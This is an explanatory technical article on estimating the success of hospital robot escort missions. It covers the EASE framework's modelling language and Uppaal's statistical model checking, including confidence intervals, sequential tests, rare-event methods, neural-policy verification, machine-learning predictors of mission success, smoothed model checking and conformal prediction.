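### From a few lines of text to a model

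Researchers call the modeller's special-purpose language a *domain-specific language*. The first escort in the example could look like this in Lestingi and colleagues' version:

```
param measurement_unit cm
define layout:
  area WARD in (0, 0) (5000, 800)
  poi WAITING in (2500, 400)
  poi CHARGER in (4800, 100)

define robots:
  robot TBOT in (200, 400) id 1 type turtlebot3_wafflepi charge 90

define humans:
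  human PATIENT in (100, 400) id 1 speed 40 is elderly_sick freewill normal

define mission ESCORT for TBOT:
  do robot_leader for PATIENT with target WAITING

define queries of mission ESCORT:
  compute probability_of_success with duration 120 runs auto
```

A "poi" is a point of interest. The waiting room is 24 metres from the patient. The last line is a query for the probability that the escort succeeds within 120 seconds.

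A translator checks the description and then writes a JSON file for each mission. A second program turns each JSON file into two files for Uppaal, the model checker that EASE uses. One contains the network of automata, and the other contains the questions to answer about it. The intermediate JSON file makes it easier to switch to a different model checker.

Much of the model comes from these short entries. "robot_leader" selects the automaton for a person who follows the robot. "elderly_sick" sets the distributions of λ and ρ, and "normal" sets the probability of obeying and the frequency of unprompted stops. The robot's type determines its speed and acceleration. The program adds the orchestrator automatically.

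Lestingi and colleagues needed 235 words to describe a four-service mission almost identical to the hospital one, while the resulting network had 863 elements, such as locations, edges and guards. They also looked at 27 service-robot scenarios from the literature that fell within the language's scope and could express 24 of them. The exceptions included exoskeletons and robots that comfort children. They intended the language for people without training in formal modelling, such as analysts who plan a hospital's workflow, but had not yet tested it with any such users.

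The translator's checks catch several kinds of mistake:

- an area with no width or height, or one that completely overlaps another
- an area that people and robots cannot reach from the rest of the floor
- a person or robot who starts outside the floor plan, or two who start at exactly the same point
- two people or two robots with the same id, or any two agents with the same name
- a service for a person, or to a destination, that the description never defines

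The checks ensure that the description is complete and consistent enough to produce a working model, but not that it matches the ward. If someone enters a sick patient as healthy, the translator accepts the description, and Uppaal estimates the chance of success for a healthy patient.

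## How statistical model checking estimates the chance of success

Uppaal estimates a configuration's chance of success by simulating the model many times and counting the runs in which the mission succeeds. Like an opinion poll, the estimate is based on a sample, so it has a margin of error.

The statistics are much older than their use in model checking. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, by Younes and Simmons (2002), proposed checking a system by simulating it and applying a test that Abraham Wald had published in 1945. The test determines only whether the probability of success meets a chosen threshold. In 2004, T. Hérault and colleagues proposed estimating the probability itself. EASE also estimates the probability, using an interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson devised in 1934.

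### From a property to an estimate

EASE generates the property from the modeller's description of the mission and expresses it in *metric temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens and by when. For the hospital mission, Uppaal has to estimate

P(◇≤τ (s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄))

which is the probability that all four services succeed within the time limit. It proceeds as follows:

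1. Uppaal simulates one run of the model. It draws random values for the patient's obedience, unprompted stops and fatigue rates as they come up.
2. If all four services succeed before τ, Uppaal marks the run true and stops it. If the clock reaches τ first, it marks the run false.
3. It repeats this with new random numbers, so that no run influences another.
4. It divides the number of true runs by the total and calculates an interval around the result.

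EASE uses only the "eventually" operator, but logics of this kind also have an "until" operator. The formula φ₁ U≤τ φ₂ holds if φ₂ becomes true within τ and φ₁ holds at every moment before that. A designer could use "until" to require the robot to keep its distance from visitors until the mission is over.

The simulator ends an unsuccessful run at the time limit, τ, and the choice of limit can determine the result. In their 2020 hospital study, Lestingi and colleagues modelled a robot leading one person along a T-shaped corridor. For a person with a severe respiratory disease, the estimated chance of arriving within 1,000 seconds was below 9.8%. In a sample simulation, the robot's controller instructed this person to stop after about 200 seconds, when their fatigue reached 0.9, and let them set off again only at about 1,200 seconds, after the limit had passed. The low estimate therefore depends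 on the controller's rest rule and the choice of τ as well as on the disease.

### Simulation and calculation

Conventional model checking explores every state a model can reach and determines whether a property always holds. This would not help in the ward, because a patient could ignore every prompt, however unlikely that is, so every configuration can fail.

*Numerical* probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of reaching the goal by listing all the states and the probabilities of moving between them, then solving equations. In a small model, for example, the robot prompts a patient up to three times, and the patient obeys each prompt with a probability of 0.95. The chance that the patient sets off is 1 − 0.05³, or 0.999875. If 100 such patients were simulated instead, all of them would almost certainly set off, but that result would show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance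 is above about 96%.

Calculation is better when it is possible. Younes and Simmons, in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, point out that numerical methods scale poorly with the size of the model and work only for restricted classes of system. The ward model has both problems. Positions, fatigue and battery charge vary continuously, and rounding just six such quantities to 100 values each would produce 10¹² combinations. A simulator only has to store the current state of one run. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for another model checker, PRISM, suggests sampling for very large models that normal model checking cannot handle.

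Engineers can also combine numerical and statistical model checking. *Numerical vs. statistical probabilistic model checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) does this for properties with one probability inside another, such as "the patient is likely to reach a point from which the mission is almost certain to succeed". With simulation alone, each check of whether a run has reached such a point would require another batch of simulations, with its own risk of error.

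### The number of runs

Suppose 92 of 100 runs succeed. The natural estimate is 0.92, but another 100 runs might give 0.89 or 0.95. For S successes in N runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is

lower end = B(δ/2; S, N − S + 1)

upper end = B(1 − δ/2; S + 1, N − S)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability, so δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. A fraction q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies below B(q; a, b). In this example, the lower end of the interval, 0.848, is the success probability at which 92 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end, 0.965, is the probability at which 92 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

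The 95% describes the procedure and is easily confused with the chance of success. If someone repeated the set of 100 runs many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability. In the corridor study, with a limit of 300 seconds, the estimated chance of success was between 72 and 82% for a young, healthy person and between 80 and 90% for a healthy older person. Lestingi and colleagues conclude that both can arrive in about five minutes "with a high degree of confidence", although their estimate implies that the younger person would miss the limit about one time in four.

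A simpler formula gives a sufficient number of runs in advance. In 1959, Okamoto proved that the share of successes in N runs exceeds the true probability by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2Nε²). The same bound applies to shares that are too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for N gives

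N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.689/0.005, or 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes it 3.689/0.0002, which raises the number of runs to 18,445. Increasing precision takes many more extra runs than increasing confidence. Making the interval five times narrower takes 25 times as many runs, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% at ε = 0.05 only increases the number from 738 to 1,060.

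Okamoto's bound requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs for ε = 0.01 and at most about 400 for ε = 0.05. These maximums apply when half the runs succeed, because outcomes vary most then.

Far fewer runs are needed when nearly all of them have the same outcome. If every run fails, the 95% interval is narrower than 0.1 after 36 runs, with an upper end of 0.097. This fits the published figure of "below 9.8%" for the person with the respiratory disease, so Uppaal probably stopped after 36 simulations in which that person never arrived in time.

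### When a yes or no is enough

A designer who only wants to know whether the chance of success exceeds the threshold π can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons adapted, instead of computing an interval. After every run, the test checks whether the evidence is strong enough for a decision.

The designer first chooses a margin, w, around the threshold. The test then compares two hypotheses:

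- H₀: the chance of success is at least p₀ = π + w
- H₁: the chance of success is at most p₁ = π − w

The designer also chooses α, the acceptable risk of rejecting a configuration that satisfies H₀, and β, the acceptable risk of accepting one that satisfies H₁. After m runs with d successes, the software calculates how much better H₁ explains the results than H₀:

R = [p₁^d (1 − p₁)^(m−d)] / [p₀^d (1 − p₀)^(m−d)]

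If R is at least (1 − β)/α, the software accepts H₁. If R is at most β/(1 − α), it accepts H₀. Otherwise it simulates another run. (The 2002 paper prints these two conditions the wrong way round.)

Suppose π is 0.8 and w, α and β are all 0.05. The test stops when R reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. Each success multiplies R by 0.75/0.85 (about 0.88), and each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.15 (about 1.67). A configuration therefore passes if its first 24 runs all succeed and fails if its first six all fail. If the true chance of success is 92%, the test needs about 40 runs on average, whereas an interval with ε = 0.05 needs roughly 130. If the true chance is close to 80%, the test also needs about 130 runs on average, and its answer means little because the designer has agreed to accept either answer when the true chance is between 75 and 85%.

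Designers can begin with high values of α and β to get a quick answer and then lower them. To check several probability requirements together, such as an 80% chance of finishing and at most a 1% chance of exhaustion, they have to divide the risk among the requirements. With n requirements, Younes and Simmons allow each a risk of β/n, so that the risk of wrongly accepting the whole set stays below β. The four services in the hospital mission don't need the risk divided, because Uppaal can check in each run whether all of them succeeded.

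EASE could use the sequential test, since its classifier learns only from the labels "success" and "failure". The test would save the most runs for configurations whose chance of success is far above or far below the threshold. However, a hospital can compare an interval with a different threshold later, whereas after a sequential test at 0.8, it would often need more runs to raise the threshold to 0.9.

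### The EASE success rule

In EASE, a configuration counts as a success if

p − ε > π

where p is the middle of the interval. When Bersani and colleagues raised the robot's speed to 85 centimetres per second, the interval was 0.87 to 0.97. This configuration passes if π is 0.8 and fails if π is 0.9, although its estimated chance of success is 92% in both cases.

The label "failure" therefore covers both the slow robot, which falls short of any sensible threshold, and the faster robot at π = 0.9, which may well meet the threshold although the runs haven't established that. Budde and colleagues recommend three answers when comparing an interval with a threshold: "yes" if the whole interval is above it, "no" if the whole interval is below it, and "unknown" otherwise. EASE labels both "no" and "unknown" as failure.

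This choice is cautious because, with a valid 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a configuration whose true chance of success is no higher than π has at most a 2.5% chance of being labelled "success". However, the classifier also learns to predict failure for some missions that would succeed nine times out of ten, so a doctor might receive reasons for a "failure" that is unlikely to happen. The published error rates don't count these cases as errors, because Bersani and colleagues compared predictions with the labels. They also don't give the value of π or the confidence level, so readers can't tell how many of the 307 failures in their test set were borderline.

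The interval's width also limits the thresholds that a hospital can use. Bersani and colleagues set ε at 0.05, so each interval is about 0.1 wide. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the lower end cannot be much above 0.9. If the hospital set π at 0.95, every configuration would count as a failure, even one that succeeded in every run. To establish a chance above 99%, the hospital would need at least 368 runs, all of them successful.

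More runs can resolve many borderline cases. If the faster robot's estimate stayed at 0.92, roughly 750 runs would bring the lower end of its interval above 0.9. EASE could do the extra runs only for configurations whose intervals contain π, which would exclude the slow robot.

### What the guarantee covers

Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. Many popular methods only achieve this on average over all possible values. Their 95% intervals may contain the true value less than 95% of the time for a system that nearly always succeeds, which is the kind of system engineers try to build.

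In a 2025 TACAS paper, Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in current statistical model checkers. When the user specifies ε and the software determines the number of runs, only two of ten tools used a provably sound method, and both relied on Okamoto's wasteful bound. By default, Uppaal recalculates the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. EASE probably used this default, since Bersani and colleagues specified ε and cited the Clopper-Pearson method.

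The Clopper-Pearson interval is sound if the number of runs is fixed in advance, but not if the results determine when to stop. A lucky series of early successes raises the estimate and narrows the interval, so the simulation may end before failures correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues tested the method with a claimed confidence of 90% and ε = 0.05 and found that, for some probabilities, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. They propose calculating the worst-case number of runs beforehand. For EASE, that would mean about 400 runs for every configuration, including those that Uppaal can now dismiss after 36. A two-step version takes fewer runs. It uses part of δ for a rough estimate, then calculates how many runs a configuration in that range needs.

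Averages are harder to estimate reliably than probabilities. If a designer wants the patient's average fatigue at the end of the mission, for example, each run gives a number instead of true or false. Budde and colleagues tested several methods on 44 benchmark problems of this type, repeating each analysis 5,000 times with a claimed confidence of 95%. In the worst case, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution was correct only 90.8% of the time, and a method that keeps sampling until that interval is narrow enough was correct only 72.3% of the time.

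Such methods can miss a large value that occurs rarely. In one small model, it occurred about once in 1,000 runs, and the normal interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time, because most batches of 500 didn't include the large value. Sound methods exist if the designer knows the smallest and largest possible values, as with fatigue, which lies between 0 and 1. Budde and colleagues recommend one that uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a margin of error around the entire distribution of results.

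With the whole distribution, designers can estimate more than averages. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to estimate quantiles and measures of risk. A hospital could estimate the time within which 95% of missions finish, or how tired patients are on average in the worst 5% of missions. The second estimate matters for frail patients, because a few can become exhausted even when average fatigue is low.

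Bersani and colleagues describe the result of a formal tool as "correct by definition and construction", in contrast to the classifier's fallible predictions. That description is too strong for statistical model checking. Even with a sound method at 95% confidence, about 50 of the intervals for their 1,000 configurations could miss the true probability. Most of these misses probably wouldn't change a label, but some near the threshold might.

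A sound interval also covers only the error from using a limited number of runs, not errors in the model of the ward. If the model's patient tires half as fast as the real one, a million runs would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong chance of success.

### Rare events

Ordinary simulation is a poor way to estimate the probability of very rare events. Suppose the robot abandons an escort if the patient ignores three prompts in a row, and a focused patient ignores each prompt with a probability of 0.01. In an escort with just three prompts, the chance of abandonment is 0.01³, or one in a million. A batch of 738 runs would almost certainly contain no examples. The 95% interval would then extend from 0 to 0.005, which is 5,000 times the true value. Estimating the probability to within 10% would take almost 400 million runs.

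*Importance sampling* makes the event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. The designer could raise the chance of ignoring a prompt from 0.01 to 0.2. The patient then ignores all three in 0.8% of runs, or about 80 in 10,000. Each ignored prompt is 20 times as likely as it should be, so each of these runs counts as (1/20)³ of a run, or 0.000125. Multiplying 0.008 by 0.000125 gives the correct probability, one in a million.

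*Splitting* keeps the original probabilities and divides the event into stages. The simulator runs until some patients have ignored one prompt, saves those states and starts many new simulations from them. It does the same with patients who have ignored two. With 10,000 short simulations per stage, or 30,000 in total, about 100 complete each stage. Multiplying the shares that complete the three stages gives an estimate that is usually within about a third of the true value.

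Each method depends on the designer's choices. Splitting needs intermediate stages, so it is little help with a sensor that fails without warning. Importance sampling doesn't need stages, but if the designer changes the wrong probabilities, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The weighted results are also no longer just true or false, so the Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare events to future work.

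These methods look for rare runs within one configuration, while the genetic algorithm that Bersani and colleagues suggest for the Sampler looks for rare configurations. A hospital worried about exhaustion might need both, because the danger could be limited to a few kinds of patient and be rare even among them.

### Choices without probabilities

A simulator needs a probability for every choice in the model, but sometimes nobody can supply one. For instance, a doctor might fetch the equipment from either of two store rooms, and the designer may not know how often they choose each.

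If the doctor always chooses the nearer room, the mission might succeed 95% of the time, and if they always choose the farther one, 55%. Without knowing how the doctor chooses, we can only say that the chance of success is between 55 and 95%. A common shortcut is to give every option the same probability. Budde and colleagues did this to simplify some of their benchmark models, where it did no harm because they were only comparing statistical methods. In the ward, it would give a 75% chance of success, which would be wrong for a doctor who always chooses the same room.

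A model that contains both open choices and chance events is a *Markov decision process*, and a rule that settles all the open choices is a strategy. With two store rooms, the designer can simulate both strategies, but 20 independent choices with two options each give more than a million strategies. *Lightweight strategy sampling* draws strategies at random, simulates each one and keeps the best and worst results, though the true worst case may be worse than anything in the sample. It is "lightweight" because the software can recreate a whole strategy from a single number and doesn't have to store a decision for every state. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) applies the idea to several objectives at once, such as finishing on time and keeping the patient rested.

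*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) takes a different approach, in which the software uses simulations to learn the model's transition probabilities and then analyses the learned model with numerical model checking. This gives statistical guarantees that account for the open choices. But Budde and colleagues note that the memory required grows with the square of the number of states, so the approach loses one of the main advantages of simulation.

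### Missions controlled by a neural network

The orchestrator in EASE follows rules that people wrote. A hospital might instead train a neural network to decide when the robot should move or wait. An engineer would learn very little about whether the mission will succeed from reading the network's millions of parameters.

T. P. Gros and colleagues developed *deep statistical model checking* for such cases. The network makes the choices that a Markov decision process leaves open. At each step, the simulator gives the network the current state, which in the ward might include the patient's position and fatigue. It then carries out the action the network selects, and chance determines what happens next. Each run still gives a true-or-false result, so the formulas for intervals and run counts stay the same.

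*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Gros and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving problem in which a car must reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The method works with any network because it uses only the network's decisions. But it needs a formal model of the environment that a computer can run, and for many robots nobody has written one.

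Measuring how often the network chooses the same action as an expert is not a good substitute for running simulations, because one wrong action can matter a great deal if the network often has to make that choice. In Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses ice without falling into a hole, a network could match the expert in every position except one and still do badly if it often reaches that position and then moves into a hole. A robot that makes the right decision everywhere except at the waiting-room door would have the same problem, since every patient has to go through that door. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives this reason for looking beyond agreement with the expert, and recommends using statistical model checking to compare the rewards that the network and the expert collect.

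Numerical model checking is sometimes possible with neural networks too. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies it to trained networks that choose their actions partly at random. The software builds only the part of the Markov decision process that the network's choices can reach, and the model checker Storm calculates the probability that the property holds. This avoids sampling error, and the size of the network matters less than in methods that analyse its layers directly. But the reachable part has to be small enough to build, which rules out a ward model with continuous positions and fatigue unless the designer simplifies it heavily.

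*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) compares formal analysis of networks with simulation-based methods, including statistical model checking. Simulation is more flexible and handles nonlinear systems better, but its conclusions depend strongly on which operating conditions the engineers sample. If they simulate the hospital robot only with patients who obey promptly, a high estimated chance of success is weak evidence that the network can handle a patient who wanders off. Engineers also tend to run these checks after training, when a poor result shows that the network isn't ready but gives little direct guidance on improving it. Some recent methods use simulation-based verification during training instead.

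## Predicting task success with machine learning

Bersani and colleagues needed an average of 436 seconds to check one configuration with the model checker. In that time, a patient following a robot at 40 centimetres per second could walk 174 metres, more than three times the length of the ward. Their trained classifier takes 72 microseconds, which is about six million times faster, but it uses 130 megabytes of memory, compared with 81 for the model checker.

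The classifier approximates the model checker's results, so it inherits any errors in the model of the ward and adds some of its own. The added errors depend on which configurations the developers check, how they label them and which learning method they choose.

### Choosing the configurations

In the 2023 experiments, the Sampler picked configurations uniformly at random. The patient's three factors have 18 combinations, so a sample of 500 contains about 28 configurations for each. Those 28 have to cover every robot speed, battery charge and starting position for the doctor, which is enough only if similar configurations tend to have similar outcomes.

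If only 1% of configurations succeeded, a random sample of 500 would contain about five successes, too few to learn from. For such cases, Bersani and colleagues suggest a guided search, which could use a genetic algorithm or simulated annealing. A genetic algorithm scores a random batch of configurations and keeps the best ones. It then combines these (for example, by taking the robot's speed from one and the battery charge from another), makes a few random changes and repeats. Simulated annealing changes a single configuration a little at a time. It keeps every improvement and occasionally accepts a worse configuration, which helps it avoid getting stuck on one that no small change would improve.

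The score is one end of the model checker's interval. The search maximizes the lower end, p − ε, to find successes and minimizes the upper end, p + ε, to find failures. When ε is fixed, as it is at 0.05 in the EASE experiments, this is equivalent to maximizing or minimizing p.

A guided search is slow because scoring each configuration requires a full model check. Twenty rounds of 50 configurations would take about five days. The search also tends to favour configurations whose simulations went well by chance, so the most promising ones need new simulations. And because rare cases would be far more common in the training set than on the ward, developers would need a separate random sample to measure the classifier's error rate. The 2023 papers leave guided search to future work. The hospital mission didn't need it, since the model checker labelled 194 of the 501 test configurations as successes.

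### Labels and learning methods

Each checked configuration becomes one training example, with the values of the seven factors and a label of success or failure. The label depends on an unpublished threshold, π, which was probably below 0.87, because Bersani and colleagues present the fast robot, with an interval of 0.87 to 0.97, as a success. A higher π would turn some successes into failures and give the classifier a different boundary to learn, so the accuracy figures below apply only to the threshold that the researchers used.

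Bersani and colleagues checked two random samples of 500 configurations. They used one to train and compare six kinds of classifier, and the other to test the best one.

| Classifier | How it works | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | Builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it | 0.988 |
| XGBoost | A variant of gradient boosting | 0.985 |
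| Random forest | Averages many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data | 0.974 |
| Decision tree | Asks a series of questions, such as "is the robot slower than 50 cm/s?" | 0.926 |
| Logistic regression | Adds up the factors with fixed weights and converts the sum to a probability | 0.760 |
| Neural network | Passes the factors through layers of weighted sums | 0.603 |

The scores come from *ten-fold cross-validation*. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained each classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part was used once for testing. Because the test examples were left out of training, a classifier could not score well by memorising them.

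AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates successes from failures. The classifier gives each configuration a score between 0 and 1 and predicts success for those that score above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more successes but also accepts more failures. The curve plots the share of successes caught against the share of failures wrongly accepted, for every possible cutoff.

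The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.1. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

The two boosting methods performed best, and a statistical test showed only a negligible difference between them. Bersani and colleagues chose the gradient boosting machine for its slightly higher median. Its AUC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the ten parts, which is unsurprising because each part contained at most 50 configurations.

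The paper doesn't explain why the other methods did worse. Logistic regression gives each factor a single weight, so it can't represent a factor whose best value lies in the middle of its range. Robot speed is one such factor in this mission, with the average chance of success peaking at around 80 centimetres per second. The neural network's result is so poor that it may reflect how the researchers prepared the data. In their model, the doctor's position is in centimetres, with values in the thousands, while battery charge varies between 11.1 and 12.4. Neural networks usually learn badly from numbers on such different scales unless someone rescales them first, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling. Decision trees are unaffected because they only compare each factor with a cutoff. This experiment therefore doesn't show that neural networks are unsuitable for the task.

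### How often the classifier is wrong

Bersani and colleagues then tried the gradient boosting machine on the second sample. (Their published counts add up to 501, although they give the sample size as 500.)

| Model checker's label | Predicted failure | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 294 | 13 |
| Success | 12 | 182 |

The classifier agreed with the model checker on 476 configurations, or 95%. A program that always predicted failure would have agreed on 61%.

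The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.026 and a false negative rate of 0.024, which are the 13 false positives and 12 false negatives divided by all 501 predictions. False positives are normally divided by the number of actual failures, and false negatives by the number of actual successes, which gives higher rates. The classifier predicted success for 13 of 307 failures (4.2%) and failure for 12 of 194 successes (6.2%).

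A doctor who sees a prediction of success also needs to know how often such predictions are wrong. Of the 195 predicted successes, 13 (6.7%) were wrong. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few errors, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is roughly 4% to 11%.

The 6.7% also depends on the mix of configurations. In the test sample, about 39% of configurations were successes, because uniform sampling makes inattentive and unsteady patients as common as any others. Suppose the model checker would label the configurations of 90% of a real ward's missions as successes, and the classifier's error rates for successes and failures stayed the same. Out of 1,000 missions, the classifier would predict success for about 844 of the 900 successes and four of the 100 failures, so only 0.5% of its predicted successes would be wrong. But it would predict failure for 56 of the successes and 96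 of the failures. More than a third of its warnings would be false, and staff might well start to ignore them.

A wrong prediction of success might leave a tired patient waiting in a corridor, while a wrong prediction of failure might only cause someone to change a plan that would have worked. If the hospital considers the first error worse, it can raise the cutoff score for predicting success and accept more false warnings.

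### What the score means

The classifier's score may differ from the mission's chance of success. In their LIME explanations, Bersani and colleagues report estimated success probabilities of 0.028 for the slow robot and 0.969 for the fast one, and they call these values consistent with the model checker's intervals.

The classifier learns from labels, so its score estimates how likely a configuration is to be labelled "success", not how likely the mission is to succeed. If the threshold π for that label is 0.8, a configuration with a 60% chance of success should score close to 0, because the model checker would almost certainly label it a failure. A configuration with a 95% chance should score close to 1. A doctor who read the first score as the probability of success would think the mission hopeless, although it would succeed more often than not.

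Developers can avoid this by training a *regressor*, a predictor that outputs a number instead of a class. Bersani and colleagues did so for the patient's fatigue in their service-robot study. Their best regressor, a random forest, had a median mean squared error of about 0.01 on a fatigue scale from 0 to 1. The square root of this is 0.1, so a typical error is about ten percentage points. The fall in predicted fatigue from 79% to 43% in the doctor's example is much larger than that, but a predicted fall of five points would be much less convincing.

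### The cost of the training data

Almost all the time needed to build a predictor goes into the model checking that produces its training data. In the service-robot study, Bersani and colleagues spent about 6.5 days checking 600 configurations, the number after which accuracy levelled off. That is about 940 seconds per configuration, more than the roughly ten minutes they mention in the text and over twice the average in the earlier experiment.

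With 600 training configurations, gradient boosting reached a median AUC of 0.96 for mission success. This is a little lower than the 0.988 from the earlier experiment, but the task was harder because the later study also varied the doctor's characteristics, both people's walking speeds, the controller's settings and the time limit. In a preliminary experiment by Bersani and colleagues, with 1,000 configurations and a slightly different set of factors, a random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.87. All three results come from versions of one simulated mission, so they are weak evidence about how many configurations a different mission would need.

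A steady average can also hide gaps in the data. In the service-robot study, the patient and the doctor each had 18 combinations of age, health and attention, giving 324 for the pair. A training set of 600 averages fewer than two examples per combination. The predictor may do well overall and still be unreliable for, say, an unsteady elderly patient with an inattentive doctor.

More configurations might not remove the remaining errors, because the labels of borderline configurations partly depend on chance in the simulations. Simulating those configurations more times might be a better use of computing time than checking new ones.

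### Smoothed model checking

EASE analyses each configuration separately and then reduces the result to a label. *Smoothed model checking* instead estimates the chance of success as a function of all the factors at once. L. Bortolussi, D. Milios and G. Sanguinetti introduced it in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) and proved that, for a class of random models, this function is smooth, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Simulations at one robot speed therefore also give information about nearby speeds.

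Small batches of simulations become useful when a curve is fitted to all of them together. If a mission succeeds in seven of ten runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success probability extends from 0.35 to 0.93, which is too wide to be much use. But if the designer does ten runs at each of 50 speeds, each batch also provides information about nearby speeds, and the fitted curve can be fairly precise.

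The method is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it with the simulation results. If kᵢ of M runs succeed at configuration θᵢ, the updated distribution is

p(f | data) ∝ p(f) × ∏ᵢ Binomial(kᵢ; M, f(θᵢ))

Here f(θ) is the chance of success at configuration θ, and p(f) is the starting distribution, or *prior*. The binomial term is the probability of seeing kᵢ successes if f were the true function. A function that gives the slow robot a 90% chance of success would make the robot's many failed runs extremely unlikely, so the update leaves that function with almost no probability.

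In the original method, the prior is a *Gaussian process*. It defines a function g that can take any value, and a formula called a *kernel* determines how closely the values of g at two configurations are related. With a typical kernel, g would be almost the same at speeds of 60 and 62 centimetres per second, while its values at 40 and 90 would be only weakly related. A second function converts g into a probability between 0 and 1. For any new configuration, the method gives an estimated chance of success and a *credible interval*, such as 0.72 with an interval from 0.65 to 0.79.

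This would suit EASE in some respects. The predictor would use the number of successful runs and not just a label, its output would actually estimate the chance of success, and a hospital could change π without retraining.

But the smoothness theorem covers population Markov chains, which count how many agents are in each state and are common in biology and epidemiology, while the ward model is a network of stochastic hybrid automata with fixed rules for the robot. If the robot must recharge when its battery falls below a limit, a tiny difference in starting charge could decide whether it makes a long detour, so the chance of success might change abruptly. The randomness in the patient's behaviour would make such changes more gradual, though nobody has proved that it removes the jumps entirely. Categories such as "healthy" and "sick" also have no natural distance between them, so the designer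 would need a kernel that can handle categories.

Computing time is another limitation. The original method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of configurations, so doubling the number multiplies the time by eight. P. Piho and J. Hillston, in *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021), reduced this time by summarising the data with a smaller set of points. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022), report that this made the estimates much less accurate, partly because the method fixed the summary points in advance. Their version chooses the points during training and processes the data in small batches. They also tried replacing the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values.

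They compared the three methods on models of an epidemic and of a chain of proteins that passes on a chemical signal. Each cell in the table below gives the root mean squared error of the predicted probability, followed by the average width of the 95% credible interval.

| Model | Original method | New Gaussian process | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 2 parameters | 0.013 / 0.042 | 0.012 / 0.019 | 0.010 / 0.047 |
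| Proteins, 3 parameters | 0.070 / 0.340 | 0.023 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.121 |
| Proteins, 4 parameters | 0.106 / 0.682 | 0.024 / 0.030 | 0.027 / 0.150 |
| Proteins, 6 parameters | out of memory | 0.019 / 0.028 | 0.016 / 0.087 |

The original method does well with two parameters and badly with four. Bortolussi and colleagues also report how often each method's credible intervals overlapped with those from ordinary statistical model checking. The original method's intervals did so 99% of the time on the four-parameter model, but intervals 0.68 wide overlap with almost anything, so this is little evidence of accuracy. The new Gaussian process was overconfident. On a set of randomly generated models, its narrow intervals overlapped with the model checker's only about 60% of the time. The Bayesian neural network's intervals overlapped about 95% of the time and were roughly 0.1 wide.

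Those random models had up to 20 parameters, and the training sets contained 5,000 configurations for each parameter. Under the same rule, EASE's seven factors would require 35,000 configurations. Checking them at 436 seconds each would take almost six months, although smoothed model checking can work with far fewer runs per configuration. With 500 or 1,000 configurations, even the original method would be fast enough for the hospital mission, but its accuracy with so little data is harder to predict.

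Even a good credible interval is not guaranteed to cover the true value. The interval depends on the prior, and Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee theirs is adequate. The software also approximates the Bayesian update, which adds error.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* provides such a guarantee for almost any predictor, regardless of its internal workings. It measures the predictor's errors on examples not used in training, and uses those errors to set a margin around new predictions.

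For a predictor that estimates the chance of success, the procedure is:

1. Set aside a calibration set, such as 200 configurations.
2. Calculate the predictor's error on each one, |f(θ) − prediction|, where f(θ) is the true chance of success.
3. Choose an accepted risk, ε, such as 0.05. (This ε is a probability, unlike the half-width of the model checker's interval.)
4. Sort the errors and take the one in position ⌈(200 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉, which is the 191st smallest.
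5. Use that error as the margin for every new prediction.

If the 191st smallest error is 0.06, a prediction of 0.85 becomes an interval from 0.79 to 0.91. If the new configuration comes from the same source as the calibration set, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 191st is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. This guarantee also holds for a bad predictor, but the margin will be wide.

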